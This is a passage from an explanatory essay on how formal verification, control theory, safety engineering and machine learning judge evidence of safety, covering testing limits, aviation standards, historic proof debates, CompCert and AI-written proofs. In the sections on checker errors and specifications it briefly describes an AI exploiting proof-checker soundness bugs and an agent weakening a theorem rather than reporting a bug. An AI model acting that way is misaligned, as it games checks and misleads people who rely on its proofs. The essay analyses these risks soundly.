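# How formal methods, control theory and empirical machine learning have disputed evidence of AI safety

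## What each community accepts as evidence of safety

Four research communities produce most of the evidence that engineers and regulators use to judge whether a computer-controlled system is safe. Researchers in formal methods describe a system mathematically and prove that it has stated properties. Control theorists design the feedback rules that keep aircraft, reactors and robots steady, and prove that those rules work for a model of the machine. Safety engineers look for the ways a system could hurt someone and show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Researchers in empirical machine learning train neural networks and judge them mainly by measuring how they perform on data, on benchmarks and under attack.

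Many people belong to two of the four communities, but the communities have argued since the late 1970s about what would settle whether a system is safe. They argued first over ordinary programs, and later over neural networks, driverless cars and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). Much of the argument arises because a proof can cover every case only for a mathematical description of the system, while tests of the real system cover only the cases somebody tried.

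### Four ideas of a good result

In formal methods, a good result is a proof that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification in every case the proof covers. Producing such a proof is called formal verification. A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. For a program that sorts lists, it requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the items of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Some researchers write the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq in which a small trusted core checks each step. Others use a verifier, which searches for the proof automatically.

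A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the property to verify is that x − x never exceeds 0.5. A simple verifier that tracks only ranges subtracts one range from the other, gets everything from −1 to 1, and cannot confirm the property. This verifier is sound, since its range contains the true answer (always 0), but incomplete, since it fails to confirm a property that holds. Splitting the range of x in half fixes the problem in this case, because each half gives results between −0.5 and 0.5. But no amount of splitting would show that the result never exceeds 0, which requires algebra to cancel one x against the other. Testing is unsound in this sense, because a tester who tries a million inputs and declares the program correct can be wrong about the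 next one.

Control theorists want a guarantee about behaviour over time, usually either stability, meaning that the system returns to its target after a disturbance, or safety in the narrow sense that the system never enters a forbidden region. They prove it for the dynamics, the equations for how the system's state changes from one moment to the next. Suppose a heating controller halves the gap between a room's temperature and the target every minute. The square of the gap then falls to a quarter of its value each minute, whatever the starting temperature, so the gap must shrink towards zero. The squared gap serves as a certificate, a mathematical object or bound whose validity implies that a property holds. Control theorists call this kind of certificate a Lyapunov function. A certificate is usually easier to check than to find. Checking the one for the room takes only simple arithmetic,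 but finding one for an aircraft can be a research problem. The guarantee applies to the real system only if the equations describe it accurately, and the gap may no longer halve each minute if someone opens a window.

Safety engineers start from the harm a system could cause. In a hazard analysis, they go through the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed. They work upwards from failures of single parts (failure modes and effects analysis) and downwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it (fault tree analysis). The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from what was then the joint body of Europe's aircraft regulators, also covers harm from a system's normal response to abnormal events outside it, even when nothing in it has broken.

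The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a factory robot behind a light curtain, the engineers might claim that the arm cannot strike a person who walks in. They argue that breaking the beam stops the arm within 0.3 seconds, that a person moving at 2 metres a second covers 0.6 metres in that time, and that the curtain stands a metre from the arm. As evidence they attach timing tests, the curtain's failure record and a maintenance schedule. A sceptical reader can then challenge a specific step, for instance by asking whether the arm would stop in time for someone running. AI companies have used the format for their own models since 2024.

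In empirical machine learning, a good result is usually a better score on a shared test. In *EfficientNet*, a typical example, Tan and Le (2019) trained a family of image classifiers and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the object in it. Their largest network classified 84.3 percent correctly, matching the best earlier network while being 8.4 times smaller and 6.1 times faster. Other researchers can repeat the measurement and try to beat the score. Tan and Le did not need to specify what a cat looks like, and could hardly have done so. The score does not establish how the network will do on any particular photograph outside the test, or on photographs of a different kind.

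Researchers who worry about deliberate interference measure whether a model withstands attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the model get it wrong. For example, changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. This is a much harder test, but a defence that passes it may still fail against attacks that nobody has thought of.

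### The National Academies report of 2025

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines the gap between the last two of these communities. It was published by the National Academies, a private institution that advises the United States on science, engineering and medicine, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the study. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee. Its members came from both communities and included Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a machine learning researcher, and Jonathan How of MIT, who works on the control of autonomous vehicles. Others came from Duke, Carnegie Mellon, Michigan, New Mexico, Virginia, IBM and Microsoft. An eleventh member, Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg, resigned in July 2024. The committee studied machine learning inside physical systems such as cars, medical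 robots and power grids, excluded chatbots, and described the field as of the end of 2024.

The committee's main finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures that must be reconciled". Safety engineers give each component a written functional specification, whereas a learned component has a set of training examples instead. Safety engineers also study how components combine, while machine learning researchers have mostly studied the component alone. The committee found little contact between the two groups, and wrote that machine learning researchers seem ready to move into safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks. In a webinar reported by Frueh (2025) in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Pappas added that safety engineers restrict the domain until the system performs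 safely within it, while machine learning researchers want a model that generalises to every environment.

The National Academies committee illustrated the size of the gap with a memorable but loose comparison. The committee gave the accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet as 97.0 percent, and called an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close that gap.

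The 97.0 percent is a top-5 score, which counts an image as right if the correct label is among five guesses. It comes from Tan and Le, whose best network scored 84.3 percent with one guess per image. Later models have passed 90 percent on a single guess, so whether the state of the art was above or below the committee's number depends on the year and the scoring rule. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) cites estimates that about 20 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and that 15 to 21 percent of the images show objects from several classes.

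A bigger problem is that the two figures use different units. The 97 percent is measured per image, while the 10⁻⁹, familiar from aviation rules, is a rate of catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Comparing them requires knowing how many images the system handles in an hour and what share of misread images leads to catastrophe.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, contains half of that conversion. It calculates that, for a flight computer taking ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission allows only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. By that standard, an error rate of 3 in 100 looks far worse than it does in the committee's comparison. But the calculation treats every wrong output as a failure of the whole system, and most misread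 images harm nobody because the next frame corrects the mistake or the radar catches it.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second and misreads 3 percent of them makes 1,080 errors an hour. To keep catastrophes below 10⁻⁹ an hour, the rest of the vehicle would have to stop all but about one in a trillion of those errors from causing one. This is only an illustration, partly because errors on neighbouring frames come in runs, but it shows how much safety depends on the rest of the vehicle.

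So although there is clearly a gap, the two figures do not measure it. Dietterich described it better without numbers, in remarks that Frueh quotes. He said that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the risk is high. Average accuracy on photographs of dogs, mushrooms and teapots is very little evidence of accuracy on pedestrians at night. The committee's practical advice still holds. It recommends extra sensors that work when the camera fails, and learned components that can report their own uncertainty, so that a car can slow down and gather more data when the uncertainty is high.

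### The 10⁻⁹ standard in aviation

The figure of 10⁻⁹ dates back to Concorde and rests on a fairly rough calculation. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Checking this total meant analysing every system at once, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it and allotted each an equal share of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The JAA text acknowledges that the hundred was an arbitrary assumption.

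Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), each catastrophic failure condition (one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft) should still have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. In addition, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Meeting the probability target is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA warns that these probability values are not its accident-rate goals, and it applies them only to hazards that engineers can control statistically.

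Engineers can measure the rate at which a valve wears out, but a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular input triggers it. The JAA regulators wrote that their methods did not directly apply to software, because nobody could feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain after development. Regulators instead turned to development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying the design against them. The process is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more damage. The FAA accepts it for complex systems in which exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical.

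Makers of conventional flight software do not demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before the software enters service, so critics of neural networks cannot fairly cite that rate as something ordinary code has already achieved. But ordinary code does have a written specification for the process to work from, which a trained network mostly lacks.

### The limit of failure-free testing

Regulators have a good arithmetical reason for not asking manufacturers to establish the number by testing. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to claim, with confidence 1 − a, that the failure rate is below p. That means a system with a rate of p or worse would have had at most a chance a of passing the same test. So n has to be large enough that

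(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/a) / (−ln(1 − p)). For small p the denominator is almost exactly p, and therefore

n ≈ ln(1/a) / p.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure per trial is below p, a tester needs about ln(1/0.05)/p, or 3/p, trials without a failure. If each hour counts as a trial, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about 3 billion hours of testing, or some 342,000 years on one unit. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

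The same formula limits what a benchmark can establish. Even a perfect score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that a network's error rate on images of the same kind is below 6 in 100,000. That limit is still far above the rates that safety engineers discuss.

Two papers published in 1993 turned this limit into a standard argument. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system whose failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. The wait is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten it to 114 years, but they add that such equipment usually costs too much to test more than ten copies. The 1.14 million years exceeds the earlier figure of 342,000 years because 10⁻⁹ per ten hours is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. It is the average wait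 for one failure; showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the target would take about 3.4 million years of testing without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts out ignorant and watches the system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Even odds of surviving a billion more hours therefore take a billion hours of failure-free observation. An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach the same confidence sooner, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior beliefs, which need their own justification.

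They also note that at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of what the test requires, so even its entire working life would be too short to confirm the claim. The same calculation, done in road miles, later became a central argument in the debate about driverless cars.

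The formula assumes independent trials, an unchanged system and representative use. When one of these assumptions fails, the evidence is usually weaker than the formula implies. A thousand nearly identical frames from an empty road amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Every repair changes the system slightly, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that it can introduce a new fault of any severity, so the earlier record of clean running no longer fully applies. If a network's makers retrain it every month, each version has little time to build up a record. Test use is not representative if an attacker will later choose the inputs. Even for ordinary changes of environment, Littlewood and Strigini note that no one knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

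The limit concerns the number of trials, which some systems can complete quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in service, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.32 years. At that test speed, a flight control computer that receives ten inputs a second would save no time. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say this leaves doubt about whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also complain that later authors credit them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They had set no fixed limit, because it depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

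The National Academies committee recommends redundancy among other measures, but how much it improves safety depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three programs vote, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that independence is itself a claim about very rare events, and confirming it takes as long as testing the whole system would. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A camera and a lidar differ more than two programs written to the same specification, so their failures may be closer to independent, though fog impairs both. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in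 Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop starts from the same limit on testing and questions whether the software itself needs to be so reliable.

The limits of testing do not by themselves justify relying on proof. Butler and Finelli concluded that, at these levels of reliability, anyone choosing between redundant software and formal verification has to rely on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Littlewood and Strigini raised two difficulties with proofs. The first is that people and proof-producing programs make mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce them. The second is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world however careful the proof is. They thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they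 knew of no such problem. By 2011 the tools had improved and more people had experience with them, but Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

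## Proof and testing of computer programs since 1979

People have proved programs correct for almost as long as they have written them. According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing did it for a small program in 1948. Robert Floyd published the general method in 1967. The person writing the proof attaches statements to certain points in the program and shows that each statement is true whenever the program reaches that point. For a loop that adds up a list, the statement might be that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. This is true before the first pass, when both are zero, and each pass keeps it true, so the total is correct when the loop reaches the end of a list of any length.

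By the 1970s some computer scientists expected proofs like this to become a normal part of programming, and a few wanted to teach them to beginners. The first famous attack on this expectation came from three computer scientists who thought their colleagues had misunderstood how mathematics works.

### Why De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected program proofs to fail

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis begin *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) by asking why anyone believes a theorem. In principle a mathematician could expand a proof into a formal derivation, in which every step follows from the last by a fixed rule, but almost nobody does. Instead the mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, who look for holes. If it survives, referees read it, and other people restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. These people find errors along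 the way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

Reading a proof does not always show whether it is correct. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who published contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group backed down only when a third group produced another proof that agreed with the American result. In De Millo and colleagues' view, a single proof adds little confidence in a theorem, and confidence comes from what the mathematical community does with the proof afterwards.

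They argued that program proofs would never get that treatment. The proof of even a tiny program could fill dozens of pages with substitutions and simple algebra, without one idea worth telling a friend. Nobody would read it, so nobody would restate it, reuse it or find its errors, and people would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

De Millo and colleagues did not expect automation to save program verification. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program matched its specification, but not how it would behave outside the limits that the specification assumed. Worse, designers who are certain that a system cannot fail tend to strip out its safety margins. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs,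 had already left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because verified programs were not supposed to have any. De Millo and colleagues also thought the scene was a fantasy. They argued that every real program of any size has mistakes, so the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

Other objections concerned specifications. People start with an informal idea of what they want a program to do, and no formal method can check whether the formal specification captures that idea. Checking a program against its specification is also useful only if somebody derived the specification independently of the program. In practice, when a program fails, its developers change either the program or the specification to fit the other, so the two stop being independent. Real specifications are also often about as big as the systems they describe. The payroll of the French national railways,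 for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

Supporters of verification answered that the field was young, and that because large programs consist of small algorithms, proofs of small algorithms would eventually add up to proofs of large programs. De Millo and colleagues replied that more than half of a typical production system is user interface and error messages, which contain no tidy algorithm. They also argued that changing one line can wreck a program, so a proof of one version gives no reason to trust the next. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability in the engineer's sense, by reusing general components that many people have examined.

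Much of this was shrewd, but "nobody will read it" is a weak reason for "nobody should believe it". Mathematicians read each other's proofs largely to catch errors, and a computer can check a fully formal proof for errors however tedious the proof is. Belief in the proof then depends on the checker, which is far smaller than the proofs it checks and which many people can read, test and try to break. A checker that a whole community uses goes through much the same social process as a theorem. De Millo and colleagues also cited results showing that some short statements have impossibly long formal proofs. But those results concern the hardest statements of a given length, and a program that somebody wrote deliberately usually works for a reason its author could write down.

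The journal printed replies in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. One came from Leslie Lamport, who works on proofs about concurrent programs. In a later note on his letter, Lamport wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. His main complaint was that it set a sensible engineer who ignores verification against an extremely naive believer in it, although he conceded that there were quite a few such believers at the time.

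### Fetzer and the physical machine

Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, which would apply even if every proof were short, readable and correct. *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program running on a computer, which causes physical events. Logic can establish facts about the algorithm, but not that a particular computer will do what the algorithm requires. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility".

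Researchers in the field were furious. A group of them replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals, since nobody claimed that verification gives an absolute guarantee. They also attacked the journal for printing the article. In an online exchange that had become abusive, Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

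By then the two sides agreed on most of the substance. A proof about a program assumes that the processor follows its manual, and sometimes it doesn't. In 1994, for example, Intel's Pentium turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions. Whether a proof is still useful depends on how often this assumption fails compared with how often the errors it rules out would occur. Processors are usually far more reliable than the software they run, so for most purposes the proof is still worth having. Fetzer's distinction is more useful as a demand that people who publish a proof list its assumptions. Proving properties of the hardware as well can shorten that list.

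### VIPER and the word "proof"

In the 1980s, British defence researchers tried to prove mathematically that a microprocessor's design was correct, and the attempt ended in a lawsuit. *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, describes what happened. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed the microprocessor, VIPER, for safety-critical uses and made it simple enough to analyse mathematically. The designers described it at several levels of detail, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates, and planned to show that each level correctly implemented the one above it.

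Avra Cohn of Cambridge used a proof assistant called HOL to prove the top step and part of the next. For the lower levels, the laboratory relied on simulation, systematic checking and less formal argument. Publicity for the chip nonetheless presented its design as proved. NASA commissioned a review from two American verification researchers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who found that the chain of formal proof was incomplete.

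Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991. It alleged, among other things, that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by calling it proved. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted a few years earlier that a court would one day have to rule on the nature of mathematical proof. This case came close to requiring such a ruling, but Charter went into liquidation before a judge could hear it.

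The parties largely agreed on what work the researchers had done, but argued about what to call it. Brock and Hunt used "proof" for a derivation in a formal logic. Martyn Thomas, who ran a British software company, warned that this standard would leave most of mathematics unproved, which was roughly the point De Millo and colleagues had made about theorems. But a customer buying a safety-critical chip needs to know which levels of the design the argument covers and how rigorously, and Charter could not learn that from the word "proof" alone. Cohn had already warned in 1989 that a proof relates one description of a chip to another, and cannot cover the physical device or its designers' intentions.

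### Hoare's concession

*How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), by Tony Hoare, one of the main founders of formal methods, surveyed the practice of large software projects. Hoare found that their reliability came from design reviews, well-targeted tests, years of removing faults from products already in use, and defensive programming, in which each part of a program checks what it receives from the other parts. Proof played only a small direct role. In another paper of that period, Hoare recalled that formal methods researchers had predicted that the programming world would welcome their work gratefully, and he counted himself the most mistaken among them.

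Hoare still valued the theory, which he thought had improved programmers' habits and their tests, but he conceded that most customers did not need proof, because ordinary engineering in 1996 kept accidental failures rare enough for them. Ordinary engineering does less well against an attacker, who can search for the one input in a billion that breaks a program and then use it every time. This is a large part of why interest in proof has revived.

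### Testing programs that have proofs

Neither side in the 1979 argument had much evidence, because hardly anyone had verified a program that people used. That changed with CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. A compiler translates the code programmers write into machine instructions, so a mistake in it can break correct programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates CompCert to 2005 and counts it among the first major successes in verifying realistic software. CompCert's central theorem states, roughly, that the compiled machine code behaves as the source program allows.

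Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah then gave CompCert a hard test. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a program that writes random but valid C programs. The researchers could not know in advance what a random program should output, so they compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

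Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The bugs they found in CompCert were in the parts without proofs. Several were in the front end, which reads the source text. In another case CompCert produced a number too large for a PowerPC instruction, because its mathematical model of the processor omitted the limit. The team found no bugs in the verified middle part, where the other compilers had many of their errors. They tested the version of CompCert then under development for about six years of processor time without getting it to produce wrong code.

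The evidence for CompCert is impressive partly because it comes from testers who were trying to break the compiler. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer chances to go wrong, but that does not explain why the testers found bugs only in the parts the proof did not cover. The proofs evidently worked even though hardly any of CompCert's users have read them.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, which are the rules the computers use to coordinate.

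Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications, one of which allowed the system to carry out a client's request twice, although it was meant to rule that out. The last two were in the verification tools, one of which could count a run as successful after the automatic prover had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test these areas, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

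The two studies agree well enough to support practical advice on testing verified programs. Proof removed the kinds of error it covered, so testing is most useful when it checks the proof's assumptions about the interfaces, the specification and the tools. This is easy to do for a compiler with a clear boundary, but harder for a system where most of the code is interface.

### Proofs written by AI

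For two decades, the work required kept such projects rare. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, reports that the proofs for the CompCert compiler take eight times as many lines as the compiler. The original proof of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years.

Language models have changed the economics of proof, a task that suits them unusually well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. A model can repeat this cycle thousands of times overnight, so it can work through the endless "NOT VERIFIED" results that De Millo and colleagues had seen as a reason for programmers to give up.

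*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes an early example of an AI-written correctness proof. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the whole proof, about 7,800 lines, for one step of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq. The step names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Paraskevopoulou guided Claude but wrote none of the proof. Human experts had earlier spent several months proving a closely related step, and Claude used their proof as a template.

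The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, meaning that it runs the software on many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. The researchers automatically turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. The theorem for each test states that no input below a certain size causes a crash.

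EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not come close to covering them. The theorems are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust a compiler.

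The attempt to prove software free of errors also uncovered errors in it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. They include a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allocated memory) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

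OpenNET and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) put the proof text at about 180 million lines of Rocq, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. If each of the 239 entry points is one such program, the total is about 143 million lines. That makes 180 million plausible, if some programs needed much longer proofs than others, and a billion implausible.

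A proof of 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions has about 33 lines per instruction. De Millo and colleagues, who were right that nobody would read such a proof, had invented a 20,000-line proof of a 300-line program to make verification look absurd. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the real proof's ratio is probably worse than theirs.

The proofs concern programs built for RISC-V, an open processor design, with musl, a small version of the standard C library. They rely on mathematical models of that processor and of Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with the larger glibc library. The theorem does not cover other builds of the same source code, because each build is a different program.

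Leip's team at the security firms Zellic and V12 has started on the more common case, and their progress shows how much work remains. Before an ordinary C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The routine that compares two strings takes 14 instructions in musl and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the team's processor. The team has proved a theorem about every run of one small program, from launch to exit. The theorem assumes one specific processor model, an operating system that never refuses the program memory, and no outside interference. It still holds if the program crashes during start-up, before its own code begins.

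### Errors in the checker

All this makes the proof checker very important. A soundness bug in a proof assistant lets it accept a proof of something false. Because anything follows from a contradiction, one such bug can in principle be used to prove any statement. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq, and they set out to verify its core in Coq itself. AI models have since found bugs in Rocq's checker.

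Such a bug mattered little to human authors, because someone honestly trying to prove a true theorem was unlikely to stumble on it. An AI system that makes millions of attempts, and whose only goal is to get the checker to accept a proof, might find the bug and use it. It would then be acting like the attacker who defeats ordinary testing, with the checker as the program under attack. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

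The usual defence against a flaw in a proof checker is a second checker, written separately. In August 2026 Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof is about 13 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that two independent external checkers accepted it. Separately written programs sometimes share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, but two checkers are much less likely to accept the same false proof than one checker alone.

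A second checker does not protect against errors in the software that runs a verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, exposed a buffer overflow. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs and that the proof assumed to be correct. The bug fits the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues described nine years earlier.

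### The difficulty moves to the specification

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is also a good example of a proof with a simple specification. Humans wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, which anyone who knows a little Lean can check. Very little software has a specification that is so short and easy to check.

"Does not crash" means much the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser, so the researchers could apply it to 123 libraries without writing down what each one is for. But a decoder that never crashes could still turn every photograph into a grey square. To rule that out, somebody has to state what the right picture is. Most programs have no document that specifies their correct output, but a few formats have a published standard. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib code in Linux follows the standard for that format.

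One way around this is to have AI write the specification too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect evidence that this often goes wrong. Both work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but other researchers did the studies they cite. In one study, researchers asked Claude for a model of etcd, a database that uses a coordination method called Raft. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of Raft, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading models, the specifications in that benchmark scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the real code.

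In another of their examples, researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem, and any proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

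Errors like this are hard to notice because the result looks like success. In a third study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 percent kept the original meaning. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that rewarding an agent for finishing the proof gives it an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of reporting the bug. This is a new form of the 1979 objection about independence. When one system writes the program, the specification and the proof, a misunderstanding in the first can carry over to the other two.

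Two methods can partly guard against a mismatch between a program and its mathematical model. A translator built on precise rules can turn the code into the model, so that correcting a mistake in a rule corrects every model. Testers can also run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the answers, much as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. Tolmach and Klaus recommend both. Neither method checks whether the theorem states the right requirement, so people who know what the program is supposed to do still have to judge that.

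### What survives of the 1979 argument

The most categorical predictions of De Millo and colleagues have failed. They wrote that no one could verify a system big enough to do a real job, but CompCert and seL4 have been verified and are in practical use. They thought automatic verification was out of the question and saw no reason why a proof should carry over to another program, even one that differed by a single line, but Claude has adapted the proof of one compiler step to a different one. Most importantly, they held that unread proofs are worthless, but tests using six years of processor time found no wrong-code error in a compiler whose proofs few of its users have read.

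Their objections about specifications have held up much better. No tool checks whether the theorem states what people want. Large parts of most programs still have no precise definition of correct behaviour, and Keles doubts that they ever will. He compares software to a car, where engineers can specify what the engine must do, but the comfort of the seat depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. The warning about overconfidence also stands, since the label "formally verified" still hides the assumptions, as "proved" did for VIPER. Keles would abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust.

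The social process still mattered, but De Millo and colleagues had looked for it in the reading of proofs, and nobody needed to read CompCert's proofs line by line. Keles argues that people came to trust CompCert and seL4 because reviewers examined what the theorems claimed, other researchers built on the systems, and users found and reported the remaining bugs. This process takes years for each system. Keles roughly guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software in the world by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, while the number of people able to judge whether a theorem is worth proving has not grown nearly as fast.

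## Control theorists and learned controllers since the 1980s

Control theorists had their own argument about proof in the early 1980s. They had spent more than a decade proving that adaptive controllers are stable. The proofs were correct, but four engineers showed that the controllers could still become unstable on practically any real machine.

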